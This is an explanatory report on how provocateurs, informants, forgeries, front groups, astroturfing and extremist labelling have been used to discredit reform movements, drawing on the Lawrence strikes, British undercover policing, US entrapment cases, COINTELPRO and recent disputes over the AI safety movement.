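# How agent provocateurs and fabricated extremism have been used to discredit reform movements

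## The methods and how they differ

Employers, police forces, intelligence agencies and political campaigners have sometimes tried to defeat reform movements by making them look violent or fanatical. Some planted infiltrators who urged a group's members to break the law. Others forged statements in a group's name, paid people to pose as ordinary supporters, or called lawful critics extremists. The known cases come from labour, civil rights, environmental and animal rights disputes, and since 2025 people have made similar accusations in the debate over artificial intelligence.

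One of the clearer cases dates from January 1912, during a strike of textile workers in Lawrence, Massachusetts. Acting on a tip from John Breen, a local undertaker, police found dynamite in the part of town where the strikers lived. Newspapers blamed the strikers, according to Spartacus Educational's *Lawrence Textile Strike*, and police arrested several people. Officers then noticed that the dynamite was wrapped in an undertakers' trade journal with Breen's name on the subscription label, according to the Digital Public Library of America's *John Breen*. Police released the suspects on 27 January and arrested Breen the same day, New Historian (2018) notes, and in May a court convicted him of planting the dynamite to discredit the strikers and fined him $500.

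William Wood, president of the American Woolen Company, also came under suspicion. An October 1912 press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past describes him as under indictment. According to Spartacus Educational, Wood had paid Breen $500 and could not explain why, and prosecutors dropped the charges. No court ever convicted the mill owners, according to Lawrence Public Library.

Breen's scheme depended on four steps, and the other methods depend on them too:

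1. An extreme act or statement appears. In Lawrence this was the dynamite.
2. Someone attributes it to the movement, as Breen did with his tip.
3. The press or other channels publicise it.
4. Support for the movement falls, or the authorities gain grounds to act against it.

In Lawrence police made arrests, but the second step in the chain, the expected loss of support, never followed. By 1 March public opinion was clearly with the strikers, according to The Samuel Gompers Papers, a documentary history of the American labour movement. Breen's exposure may have had little to do with that. On 24 February police and militia had attacked a crowd of parents who were sending their children to safety in other cities, and the publicity forced the governor and Congress to investigate.

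The strike also had real violence. Two days after Breen's arrest, strikers smashed trolley car windows, and that evening someone shot and killed a bystander, Anna LoPizzo. The authorities charged two strike leaders with murder on the theory that they had incited the crowd. An extreme act can therefore start the chain without a plot behind it. Chase (2017), a writer on nonviolent resistance, points out that sincere activists sometimes behave just as a paid disrupter would. *The Invisibilities of Social Control* (Deflem, 1992) explains that police can also produce lawbreaking unintentionally, when heavier enforcement provokes more of it.

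The AI safety movement consists of groups and individuals who campaign for limits on advanced AI because they fear severe or catastrophic harm. One group, PauseAI, wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. Its article *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* lists its methods as informing the public, talking to decision-makers and organising events. Other supporters work inside the AI companies. The movement's rich backers include Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After an attacker tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in April 2026, PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, faced questions about the attack (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Attention surged in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the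 end of the decade. Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth such departure or mass statement since 2023, and the first to draw this kind of public backing from senior colleagues.

### Telling the methods apart

An *informant* is a person inside a group who secretly reports on it to police, a company or another opponent. Informants are common, so finding one in a group is weak evidence that anyone incited a crime there. The *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* of the Senate committee that investigated US intelligence agencies in the 1970s cite an audit of FBI domestic intelligence cases. The bureau had used informants in 85 percent of those cases and electronic surveillance in 5 percent.

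An *agent provocateur* joins a group under false pretences, or is a member who takes pay, and urges others to commit acts that will harm the group. Chase reserves the term for paid government agents, which is too narrow for labour history because companies hired provocateurs too. ICNC's *How Agent Provocateurs Harm Our Movements* (2021), from a centre that studies nonviolent conflict, uses the looser phrase "fake activists working undercover", which would also cover an informant who incites no one. Urging others to act is what distinguishes a provocateur from an informant, though one person can report for months and only later begin to incite.

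Breen was neither of these. He persuaded nobody to do anything, and committed the crime himself so that police would blame the strikers. Such an act is a *false flag*. A *forgery* does the same with words, by putting the name of a group or person on a letter, leaflet or post they never wrote. False flags and forgeries are both *fabricated extremism*, meaning violent or extreme words or acts that opponents disguise as the movement's own. Provocation fits that description less well, because real members carry out the act.

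A forger uses a real name, whereas the operator of a *sock puppet*, an online account under a false identity, usually invents a person. The invented person may support the sponsor. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026) describes a network that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia and attacked export controls, and traces it to an Israeli influence operation. The invented person may instead pose as an opponent to discredit the opponent's side. According to the newsletter Obsolete, reporters suspect this of "Jonathan Doomer", an account with violent anti-AI posts that they linked to an industry-funded group.

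A *front group* is an organisation that presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor funds or directs it. Its staff are real and may believe everything they publish. Much of its influence comes from its name. Techdirt's *Don’t Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that American political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, draw influence from their names as well as their money. A lobby group that openly lists its funders is not a front group, even if its name is misleading.

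*Astroturfing* makes a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. A front group hides who is speaking, while astroturfing exaggerates how many people agree or misrepresents how they came to agree, though the boundary is blurred in practice. Build American AI, a group funded by the industry-backed committee Leading the Future, advertised more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. The word "grassroots" was misleading because it implied that the support had arisen spontaneously. The supporters may well have agreed with what they signed, and charities also recruit through advertisements.

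In *extremist labelling*, an official, company or publication calls lawful critics extremists, terrorists or foreign agents, often under its own name. This requires no infiltrator or false identity. After the attack on Altman's home, a news site called Acutus wrote of "anti-technology extremism" among safety advocates, according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. PauseAI was a target of the coverage and has an interest in the matter. The article also calls Acutus a fake publication with invented journalists. If so, the coverage combined two methods. A label can be accurate when it describes people who committed or urged violence, but it becomes more misleading the further the speaker extends it beyond them.

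| Method | Who acts | Whom it deceives | Crime | Where it enters the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant | A member or recruit who reports in secret | The group | Usually none | Steps 3 and 4, by supplying private facts or grounds for arrest |
| Agent provocateur | An infiltrator or paid member, then the members who follow | The group, then the public | Often; where conspiracy is a crime, agreeing to act can suffice | Step 1 |
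| False flag | An opponent alone | Police, press and public | Usually, by the opponent | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Forgery | An opponent writing in another's name | The public, allies or members | Sometimes | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Sock puppet | The operator of an invented account | Readers and journalists | Seldom | Step 1 when it poses as the movement, step 3 when it amplifies |
| Front group | Real staff with a hidden sponsor | Public and officials | Usually none, unless it breaks disclosure law | Steps 2 and 3 |
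| Astroturfing | Paid or solicited supporters | Officials and press | Usually none | Steps 3 and 4, by making opposition to the movement look larger |
| Extremist labelling | A critic, often under their own name | The public, if the label is false | None in itself | Step 2, by extending one person's act to a whole movement |

These differences affect how a movement can defend itself. A false flag stops discrediting the movement once someone identifies the culprit, as happened with Breen. Provocation is harder to answer because the members really did what the newspapers report. Even if the movement proves that an infiltrator suggested it, the members still share the blame.

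### Marx on outside interference

Covert discrediting is one of a larger set of tactics, and the sociologist Gary T. Marx gave the fullest early account of them. *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (Marx, 1979) focuses on the US government because hearings and lawsuits, including those about the FBI's COINTELPRO operations, had exposed more of its conduct. Marx expected his categories to fit private opponents too.

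Marx sorted the strategies into twelve pairs, each made up of one that helps a movement and one that harms it. Outsiders can improve a movement's public image or damage it, give it information or gather information on it, supply money and premises or cut them off, and protect its freedom or burden it with surveillance and prosecutions. They can also raise or lower morale, recruit supporters or drive them off, build up leaders or destroy them, and encourage solidarity or quarrels inside the group. They can help the movement find allies or set it against them, and assist or sabotage a particular march or meeting. The last two pairs are more general and concern whether the movement can act together, and whether its energy goes to its goals or to defending itself.

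One tactic can serve several of these purposes. *Snitch-jacketing* means falsely making a loyal member look like an informant so that the group turns on them. It can remove a leader, start a feud and discourage recruits all at once.

Most fabricated extremism falls into the category of public image. Marx distinguished three kinds of damaging material that officials fed to journalists. Some of it they invented. Some was true but private, and known to them only through wiretaps or informers. The rest was accurate "only in a contrived sense", because officials had created the event that the press then reported, and a journalist who checked the story would find that the event had happened. Officials might provoke activists into breaking the law, break it themselves and let the movement take the blame, or tempt a leader into vice.

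He found far less evidence of outsiders helping movements. Officials leaked technical information to consumer and environmental groups, and the CIA gave large sums to American student, labour and church organisations. Some help was a means of control. The Russian police set up trade unions, and the FBI created moderate Klan-type groups that it could steer. Infiltrators also often had to do useful work for a group to earn its trust.

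Marx offered five explanations for the US government's increasing interference since the 1930s, and thought none sufficient alone. Governments react to real crises, and also to imagined ones. Agencies and their chiefs want to expand. New surveillance technology and a surplus of trained cold-war agents create a temptation to use them. And a society may find it useful to have enemies to unite against.

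Marx warned against crediting the FBI with the failures of the groups it targeted. Of its main targets, the Ku Klux Klan, the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party and the Black Panthers failed to reach their goals, and most of them shrank. The antiwar, student and moderate civil rights movements held or gained strength until they had won most of what they wanted, despite massive efforts against the first two. Marx argued that the groups that failed were ideologically extreme, had few outside sympathisers to draw on, and might well have failed anyway. Small radical groups tend to split whether or not anyone has infiltrated them. Mass movements struggle to keep people who gain little by taking part and will share in any victory even if they stay at home.

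Marx also had something like a natural experiment. The FBI gave up domestic intelligence from 1924 to 1936, and movements did not suddenly become more effective. Nor did they flourish after 1975, when the bureau and local police cut back again. But the earlier comparison covers only federal agents, and private employers were spying on workers in those years. Marx quotes an estimate that labour spying was a major factor in a one-third fall in union membership between 1920 and 1929, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes. He concluded that agents had often been decisive for particular people, groups and events, but were only one influence among several on the fate of national movements.

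### Five levels of proof

*Attribution* is the work of establishing who was behind an act, a statement or an account, and how certain that is. Claims about covert action fall into five levels, strongest first:

1. **Admitted or officially found.** The responsible body concedes the act, or a public inquiry establishes it. The Senate committee's findings on the FBI belong here.
2. **Found by a court.** Breen's conviction is an example.
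3. **Shown by leaked or released documents.** Many FBI operations first came to light this way.
4. **Supported by circumstantial evidence.** Wood's unexplained payment to Breen points to his involvement without proving it.
5. **Alleged.** Someone makes the accusation, and the support for it is thin or absent. In September 2026 users of X called warnings about AI a bought influence campaign, as Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports. Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog and is a party to the dispute, grants that well-funded groups do promote those warnings, but funding alone does not establish deceit.

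Each claim is assigned its own level, so claims about the same episode can have different levels. In the Lawrence case, the claim that the dynamite was planted is at level two, and the claim that the mill president was involved is at level four.

Secrecy biases the record in both directions. Many operations never surface, and according to Inside Higher Ed, those that did in the early 1970s often came out through stolen files or former agents who went public. But a group that knows informers exist can also use them, in Marx's words, as "an explanation for failures that may lie elsewhere".

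## Infiltrators who urge a group to break the law

Provocation usually begins as ordinary informing. An infiltrator earns the members' trust, then suggests a crime or supplies the means to commit one, and the operation ends in arrests or in the infiltrator's exposure. Gary Marx, in *Ironies of Social Control*, calls the police version "covert facilitation", in which officers or their agents secretly and deliberately encourage people to break the law.

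### From recruitment to arrest

Some infiltrators are police officers. Inside Higher Ed quotes Marx's 1974 paper, *Thoughts on a Neglected Category of Social Movement Participant*, in which he noted that forces often picked officers who had only just joined, some of whom had deliberately skipped the police academy. These recruits were young enough to fit in, few people could recognise them as police, and they needed no elaborate cover story.

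Others are civilians in trouble with the law, who inform to "work off" a charge. In some American cities, Marx found, drug informants earned one point for each purchase of marijuana and two for harder drugs, and the authorities dropped the charges once they reached a set total, such as ten. Others inform for money. US federal agencies spent $43 million on informants in 1987 and about $100 million in 1995, according to figures in *Recent Developments In Undercover Policing* (Marx, 1995). A 1988 law also let prosecutors give informants up to a quarter of any assets seized. One man who had earned more than $1 million this way said he would have liked to be an undercover officer, but that the police weren't paid enough.

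Infiltrators can join a group more easily than they can gain its trust. The protest groups of the 1960s, for example, had shifting memberships and loose leadership, and they hardly screened anyone. Infiltrators earn trust over time by being useful. Edward Graham, a Seattle shipyard worker, was a paid spy for a local employers' association around 1920, known as "Agent #17". According to the University of Washington, he took the minutes for one union, and he audited the books and served as chairman of a regional defence committee that arranged legal help for members in jail or on trial.

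Nick Gratwick, or "Radio Nick", did much the same in Britain. According to Lubbers and O'Driscoll's *UK: ‘Radio Nick’*, Thames Valley Police hired him through a small private intelligence firm to infiltrate the 1995 protests against a new road at Newbury. He set up the protesters' radio system, took charge of their supplies and cash, and betrayed key defences. He then infiltrated Greenpeace, the street protest group Reclaim the Streets and several animal rights campaigns, where he provided megaphones and often drove the minibus. He stopped working for the police in 2003 but kept reporting to private companies until 2006, when suspicious activists shut him out. Gratwick admitted his role during a 2025 trial on unrelated charges, and the police confirmed it, which they almost never do. He did real damage, but Lubbers and O'Driscoll's account contains no sign that he urged anyone to commit a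 crime.

In 1971 a group of antiwar activists in Camden, New Jersey, planned to break into a draft board office and destroy its files. Robert Hardy joined them as an FBI informant and, as Marx recounts, gave them leadership, training and equipment. He showed them how to cut glass quietly, open filing cabinets without a key and walk along the edge of a roof. "I taught them everything they knew," he said later. The activists had come up with the plan, but they might never have managed it without him. Other provocateurs also supply the plan. A man known as "Tommy the Traveler" posed as an organiser for a student antiwar group and offered its members guns, bombs and guerrilla training. At least two accepted, according to Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs*.

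The FBI waited until the Camden group was inside the building before arresting them. Conspiracy laws allow police to make arrests much earlier, because an infiltrator who gets people to agree to a plan may already have brought about the offence.

### Why a watcher starts to incite

Marx based his 1974 paper on dozens of infiltrations, using stolen files, the testimony of former agents, and older records of spying on unions and the left. According to Deflem's summary, Marx later listed four ways hidden conduct comes to light: by accident, through insiders who talk, through researchers who go undercover, and through compulsion, as in official hearings. The first two are especially likely to expose operations that went wrong or troubled a participant. Marx's cases can therefore explain how incitement comes about, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

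Paying infiltrators by results is one reason they urge groups to break the law. Most groups that police infiltrate are doing nothing illegal, and an audit of FBI domestic intelligence investigations found that only about 1 percent led to convictions, as Marx notes. In 2005 and 2006 an undercover Maryland State Police agent, "Lucy", reported on opponents of the death penalty and learned that they planned to set up a table at a farmers' market. An agent who needs something better to report can make it up. Detroit police recorded in their file on Martin Glaberman, a Marxist writer, that a "Third World Liberation Army" had trained in his basement, but he told Inside Higher Ed's columnist that his house had no basement.

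Infiltrators can also get results by bringing about a real crime. Critics in the 1920s accused American detective agencies of doing this by setting up radical organisations and stirring up labour trouble so that they could charge clients for exposing it, according to *Labor Spies* (2013), a historical article on the trade.

Infiltrators also have to keep up their cover. An FBI informant in the Ku Klux Klan, who admitted beating people severely, said that he "couldn't be an angel and be a good informant". The same pressure affected the case of Qubilah Shabazz, a daughter of Malcolm X, whom prosecutors accused of hiring a hit man, actually an informant, to avenge her father. Marx reports that Shabazz hesitated, asked to pause the plan and missed a meeting, and that the informant made 38 of their 40 telephone calls. When asked why he had not tried to talk her out of it, he said that a hit man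 would not agree to kill someone "and then say it's wrong".

Handlers, the officers who direct informants, have their own reasons to want a crime. Many police departments have counted arrests and seizures when deciding whom to promote, and a long operation that produces nothing is hard to justify. Marx describes a 1973 case in which two informants for the US Drug Enforcement Administration were told to arrange a heroin shipment. They recruited a seller in Asia and a buyer in America. The agency wanted to seize the drugs and arrest the courier, and did not plan to prosecute the seller or the buyer.

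A handler who never tells an informant to incite, or even forbids it, can still encourage it by rewarding only the reports that incitement makes possible. The lack of an order is therefore weak evidence that an agency is innocent, and an infiltrator's incitement is weak evidence that superiors planned it.

### Company spies and the unions

The best figures on private infiltration come from the La Follette Committee, a US Senate inquiry into violations of workers' rights that began in 1936. Most of the agencies it subpoenaed tried to destroy their records, but the committee still counted 3,871 labour spies at work between 1933 and 1937, according to the encyclopedia article *La Follette Committee*. The largest agency, Pinkerton, had operatives in practically every union in the country, including 55 in the United Auto Workers. The committee concluded that espionage was the most efficient method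 management knew for preventing unions from forming and weakening existing ones.

Many of the spies held union office. The Spectator (1937) reported that Pinkerton gave the committee a list of 132 employees who belonged to unions, 47 of them union officials, including six presidents and nine recording secretaries. In Flint, Michigan, the centre of General Motors' production, membership of the local union fell from 26,000 in 1935 to 122 in 1936, and The Spectator blamed union officials who were paid by employers. Spies very likely did much of the damage, since companies could dismiss anyone the spies named. Despite the infiltration, the auto workers struck in Flint that winter and won recognition from General Motors in February 1937.

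The committee's figures cover spying but do not show how many of those spies incited anyone. Pinkerton defended its work as crime-fighting. It offered the senators a file of more than two thousand convictions for labour-related assaults, bombings and murders, but refused to give its sources.

The pacifist minister A. J. Muste left a first-hand account of incitement. In 1919, seven years after Breen planted his dynamite, Muste led a second textile strike in Lawrence. Police beat pickets from the first morning, and some strikers wanted to attack strikebreakers in return. In the sixth week police mounted machine guns at several main junctions. A member of the strike committee then urged the workers in a speech to turn the guns on the police. Others objected that "they can't weave wool with machine guns", and the committee voted him down.

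The historian Leilah Danielson's chapter *Pragmatism and "Transcendent Vision"* reports that a week later Muste found what he considered conclusive proof that the man worked for a detective agency and had made the speech at the police's request. Some weeks later, the strike's financial secretary confessed to Muste that he was also a spy, and that he and the mill employers had schemed to set Muste up for murder.

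Waging Nonviolence published a tidier version from an activist who knew Muste, in which Muste investigates the man and exposes him, and the union stays nonviolent and wins. Danielson's account is more instructive because in it the committee rejects the proposal before anyone knows who is paying for it. But both versions come from Muste's memory, and neither describes the proof.

### Police officers among protesters

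Mark Kennedy, a Metropolitan Police officer, lived among British environmental activists as "Mark Stone" from 2003 until they unmasked him in 2010. In April 2009 police arrested 114 people in Nottingham just before a planned occupation of the Ratcliffe-on-Soar coal power station. A jury convicted twenty of conspiring to commit aggravated trespass. Six others were awaiting trial when their lawyers asked about Kennedy's role, and prosecutors dropped the case against them in January 2011.

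That July the Court of Appeal quashed the twenty convictions because the prosecution had not disclosed Kennedy's secret recordings of the activists, which supported the defence. The judges added that he had gone well beyond what his superiors authorised and was arguably an agent provocateur, though they did not have to decide the point. Kennedy has denied inciting anyone, and the twenty had admitted at their trial that they meant to shut the power station down.

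Kennedy's exposure helped bring about the Undercover Policing Inquiry, which began public hearings in 2020. Its interim report of June 2023 covers the activities from 1968 to 1982 of the Special Demonstration Squad, a London police unit that infiltrated political groups. Officers had used dead children's identities and had sexual relationships with people they were spying on. Sir John Mitting, the inquiry's chair, concluded that the squad's results had not justified its methods, and that it would have been closed quickly if the public had known about them. He thought that only three of the groups had been legitimate targets. He mainly criticized the squad's intrusion into lawful politics, and his criticism does not establish that officers regularly incited people to break the law. Lubbers and O'Driscoll noted that in late 2025 the inquiry was still examining the squad's later years and Kennedy's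 unit.

The most serious British allegation concerns Bob Lambert, an officer of the squad who infiltrated animal rights activists in the 1980s. In 2012 the MP Caroline Lucas told Parliament that an activist had accused him of planting an incendiary device in a London department store in 1987. Lambert has denied it.

During a protest at a summit in Montebello, Quebec, in August 2007, a union leader confronted three masked men, one of whom was holding a rock, and told them to leave. A video showed the men moving towards the police line, where officers took them to the ground and led them away. Viewers noticed that the men's boots had the same soles as those of the police. The Quebec provincial police first denied any connection, then admitted within days that the three were its officers. The force said that they had been sent to identify violent demonstrators, and that protesters had found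 them out because they refused to throw anything. The officer with the rock may have been protecting his cover or encouraging others, and the video does not show which.

### Two bomb cases

In November 1988 police arrested Fran Trutt, an animal rights activist, as she placed a radio-controlled bomb near the parking space of Leon Hirsch, the head of US Surgical. The bomb was real and could have killed someone. US Surgical, a Connecticut company, used live dogs to train its sales staff in surgical stapling. A security firm working for the company had paid people to befriend Trutt, and one of them, Marc Mead, drove her and the bomb from New York to the company's headquarters. Trutt said that the informants had given her money for the bomb and pressed her to go on when she wavered. US Surgical acknowledged the surveillance but denied inciting the attack. Trutt ended the case with a plea in 1990,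 so no jury decided how far the informants had pushed her.

Eric McDavid's case began with an eighteen-year-old informant, "Anna", whom the FBI paid about $65,000 in total. McDavid and two younger friends talked with her about sabotaging targets in northern California, including a dam and a government forestry laboratory. Anna bought food and materials, drove the group around, provided bomb-making instructions and found them a cabin that the FBI had fitted with recording equipment. Agents arrested the three in January 2006, before they attacked anything. McDavid's friends pleaded guilty and testified against him. In 2007 a jury rejected his claim of entrapment, and a judge sentenced him to nearly twenty years.

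He served about nine years. Prosecutors eventually conceded that they had failed to give the defence some documents from the FBI's files, including letters relevant to his claim that Anna had led him on romantically. He pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and went free in January 2015.

The table grades two separate claims about each case on the five-level scale, where 1 is the strongest evidence and 5 the weakest.

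| Case | An infiltrator was present | The infiltrator urged or equipped a crime |
|---|---|---|
| American unions, 1933–37 | 1: Senate inquiry and Pinkerton's own list | 5 for the agencies in general |
| Lawrence, 1919 | 4: Muste's recollection | 4: he reported the speech, but did not describe his proof of who paid for it |
| Camden, 1971 | 1: admitted | 1: Hardy's own account |
| "Radio Nick", 1995–2006 | 1: he and the police confirmed it | No claim of this kind in the account of his career |
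| Ratcliffe-on-Soar, 2009 | 1: admitted | 4: "arguably", in the appeal judges' view |
| Bob Lambert, 1987 | 1: admitted | 5: alleged and denied |
| Montebello, 2007 | 1: admitted | 4: video of the rock, with incitement denied |
| Fran Trutt, 1988 | 1: the company acknowledged it | 4: Mead drove her; 5 for the money and the pressure |
| Eric McDavid, 2006 | 1: the government's own witness | 1 for equipping the group; 4 for urging it on |

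In most of these cases somebody eventually admitted the infiltration. Incitement is much harder to prove, because it depends on private conversations and on what the members would have done anyway.

### Entrapment in court

An agent's bad behavior is not enough to establish entrapment. In US federal courts, defendants must first produce some evidence that the government induced the crime, and merely offering an opportunity does not count as inducement. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendants were predisposed to the crime, meaning ready and willing to commit it before any agent approached them. In *Hampton v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who sold government agents heroin that an informant had supplied, because he had conceded that he was predisposed.

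Defendants occasionally win. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Nebraska farmer who had ordered child pornography by post. Government agents had spent more than two years sending him letters from invented organisations, and the prosecution could not show that he had been willing to commit the crime before the letters began. The Camden raiders were acquitted in 1973 for a different reason. Hardy turned against the FBI and helped the defence, and the judge told jurors that they could acquit if they found the government's part in the crime shockingly unfair.

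The entrapment defence usually fails, and it has been tested most often in terrorism prosecutions since 2001. In the "Newburgh Four" case, an informant offered $250,000 to men from a poor town in New York State to bomb a synagogue and shoot down military aircraft. The FBI supplied inert bombs. According to *Terrorists, Informants, and Buffoons* (Laguardia, 2013), the informant had a history of fraud, and recordings contradicted what he had told his handlers. The entrapment defence still failed. *Mother Jones Report Scrubs Facts of Terrorists*, an article defending such stings, notes that Judge Colleen McMahon cited hours of recorded rants about Jews when she found that the leading defendant, James Cromitie, was predisposed to commit the crime. McMahon later ordered the early release of all four men and was scathing about the government's role in creating the plot.

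Predisposition is therefore the main obstacle to an entrapment defence, and it is a particular danger for activists. Angry talk about sabotage is common in protest groups, and a prosecutor can play it to a jury as proof that the speaker was willing all along. An infiltrator who encourages such talk can create evidence against a later claim of entrapment. Defendants also struggle to persuade jurors both that they never agreed to a plan and that an agent talked them into it. The threat of a long sentence pushes many to plead guilty before trial. American courts generally apply the defence only to inducement by the government or people working for it. Trutt's companions worked for a private company, so the defence would have been of little use to her.

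Counts of entrapment vary with the definition. Up to 2011, US stings had led to the prosecution of 158 terrorism defendants, 49 of whom had joined plots led by a provocateur, according to figures by the journalist Trevor Aaronson in The Nation's *The Wonderful American World of Informers and Agents Provocateurs*. Those 49 were 31 percent of the sting defendants but about 10 percent of all 508 terrorism defendants, and the stings' defenders prefer the lower figure. A later study found an informant or undercover agent in 317 of 580 terrorism cases, and signs of entrapment in most of those 317, as BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reports. These signs are a researcher's measure, and many cases that show them would not meet the legal test for entrapment.

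Entrapment is not a defence in British law, but a judge can halt a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime. Canadian judges can also halt a case if police induced the offence, or if they offered the opportunity without reasonable suspicion or a genuine inquiry. These rules put more weight on police conduct and less on the defendant's character. Even so, the Ratcliffe convictions were overturned and McDavid was released because prosecutors had withheld evidence, not because of an argument about incitement.

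### The police case and the line to incitement

Police have good reasons to use infiltrators, because people who plan a bombing do not report themselves and often there is no victim or witness until it is too late. Supporters, whose arguments Deflem summarises, add that infiltration lets police enforce the law more equally, and that deception is justified to stop serious crime if officers have grounds for suspicion and work under supervision. Opponents reply that it makes officers commit the wrongs they are supposed to prevent, invades privacy and destroys trust. Marx accepted undercover work only under strict control and after police had considered the alternatives.

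Even deliberate provocation can save lives. Marx recounts that after a wave of bombings of churches and synagogues around Meridian, Mississippi, in the 1960s, the FBI and local police helped pay two Klansmen $36,500 to get two others to bomb a Jewish businessman's home. Police were waiting, one of the bombers died, and the attacks stopped. The authorities were already convinced that the two men they set up had carried out the earlier bombings, but they had no such grounds for suspicion in most of the political groups that police infiltrated.

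Marx therefore distinguished between criminal and political investigations. A criminal investigation usually ends in court, where a judge and a defence lawyer can examine what the agent did. Political surveillance seldom leads to a prosecution, and officials can rewrite the guidelines that govern it. He warned that accepting undercover methods in criminal investigations makes it easier to use them in political ones.

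Police have defined incitement differently. In *American Hustle* (2014), a former federal firearms agent recalls learning that a target had to be already engaged in the crime, "not enticed into its commission". A police manual that Marx quotes was far more permissive, allowing officers to suggest the offence, build a close relationship to overcome the target's distrust, offer more than one chance to commit the crime and reduce the risk of getting caught.

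Four facts help to show whether an agent gathered evidence of a crime or created it: who first proposed the crime, whether the group could have carried it out without the agent's help, what the agent did when someone hesitated, and what grounds for suspicion existed beforehand. An agent who joins a plot already under way and lets it run until police can make arrests is gathering evidence, but one who keeps telephoning a reluctant suspect, as the informant did with Shabazz, has begun to create the crime.

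## The FBI's COINTELPRO programmes

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran five secret programmes to disrupt American political groups. It called them COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", because they used methods the Bureau had developed against foreign spies. The Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, chaired by Frank Church, thought "covert action" was a more accurate name. The fullest account is the committee's staff study, *COINTELPRO* (1976), which is based on more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents, sworn testimony from the officials who ran the programmes, and interviews with several targets. Bureau staff recorded what they planned, why, and what they thought they had achieved, so the evidence is much better than for most infiltration cases.

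### Five programmes

| Programme | Years | What prompted it | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | The party's past role in Soviet espionage, and court rulings that made members hard to prosecute | Party members; from 1960 also people and groups supposedly under communist influence |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | The party's Trotskyist ideas, election candidates and support for racial integration | Members, and outsiders who sponsored antiwar marches with them |
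| "White Hate" | 1964–71 | Klan violence against civil rights workers | 17 Klan groups and nine others, such as the American Nazi Party |
| "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" | 1967–71 | The urban riots of summer 1967 | Groups ranging from the Black Panthers to Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) |
| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Student protests, especially at Columbia University | Almost every antiwar group, and many students, professors and small newspapers |

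Field offices proposed 3,247 actions, and headquarters approved 2,370. Of the approved actions, 1,388 targeted the Communist Party and 45 targeted the Socialist Workers Party. The other three programmes accounted for the remaining 937, so the operations against black and student groups, now the best known, made up less than 40 percent of the total.

The FBI explicitly aimed to discredit people. In the letter that launched the Black Nationalist programme, it told its offices to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" the groups and their supporters. When headquarters expanded the programme in March 1968, it listed five long-range goals: prevent alliances between militant groups, stop the rise of a "messiah" such as King, prevent violence, keep the groups from gaining "respectability", and stop them recruiting young people.

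The programmes' names did not reliably describe their targets. The official who supervised the Black Nationalist programme admitted that many of its targets were simply organisations with mostly black members, and his New Left counterpart could define that term only as "more or less an attitude". Headquarters once approved action against two students over a protest sign bearing a four-letter word, while conceding that the New Left did not seem to be behind the protest. The White Hate programme, by contrast, kept fairly closely to its original list of targets.

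### How an action was approved

In February 1969 the San Diego office wrote to headquarters about a man who advised people facing the military draft at the city's Message Information Center. He had happened to be present when federal agents arrested one draft violator, and had been at a "crash pad" shortly before agents arrested another there. Headquarters replied on 6 March. A real informant then remarked at a meeting of the center that it was "strange" that agents had arrested both violators so soon after the man learned where they were. On 30 April the office reported that the center and related groups had "completely ostracized" him. The operation took about ten weeks and required only a false interpretation of true facts.

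Field offices chose most of the targets but could not act without permission from headquarters. Each proposal went to the section responsible for the relevant programme, and a supervisor's recommendation then moved up the hierarchy. The lowest official who could approve a proposal was the assistant director in charge of domestic intelligence, and many proposals reached J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director.

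Reviewers mainly wanted to avoid "embarrassment to the Bureau", which meant both bad publicity and letting a target discover the FBI's interest. Agents therefore wrote anonymous letters on shop-bought stationery and gave stories only to reporters they trusted. Reviewers also weighed the possible harm to a target against the expected benefit. The New Left supervisor said that before approving a letter meant to break up a marriage, he would ask what the break-up would do to disrupt the movement. The Bureau's inspectors checked whether offices ran the programmes efficiently, but the official in charge of inspections testified that nobody had told them to consider whether the programmes were proper.

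Offices usually reported results every ninety days, and headquarters told them to credit the Bureau whenever the cause of a result was in doubt. Even so, they reported results for only 527 actions, or 22 percent of those approved. Agents who reported a good result often received a commendation or a cash award, so they too had an incentive to exaggerate.

### What the Bureau did

The committee's staff calculated that about 28 percent of approved actions tried to set members against each other or to split potentially allied groups. Roughly as many spread propaganda. Another 9 percent used government powers such as tax audits and selective arrests, 4 percent exposed alleged communists inside other organisations, and 3 percent involved contacting employers. These figures are approximate because the staff worked from the Bureau's summaries. The staff gave no separate figure for snitch-jacketing.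 They also found that 18 percent of all actions, and 39 percent of those against the New Left, directly targeted speaking, teaching, publishing or meeting, though these actions overlap with the other categories.

**Anonymous and forged letters.** In 1967 the Bureau invented a Klan disciplinary body, the "National Intelligence Committee", and sent members a letter in its name dismissing the Klan's North Carolina leader and suspending its national head, Robert Shelton. When Shelton complained to the FBI, agents told him the matter was outside their jurisdiction. They then used his complaint as a pretext to find out whether postal inspectors would investigate, without telling the inspectors that the Bureau had written the letter.

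Other letters were about private lives. In 1970 the St. Louis office wrote anonymously to the husband of an officer in ACTION, a civil rights group with black and white members, to confirm his suspicion that she was having affairs with black men in the group. The office's informants did not know whether this was true. Four months later the office reported the couple's separation as a "tangible result", though it admitted that the letter was probably not the only cause.

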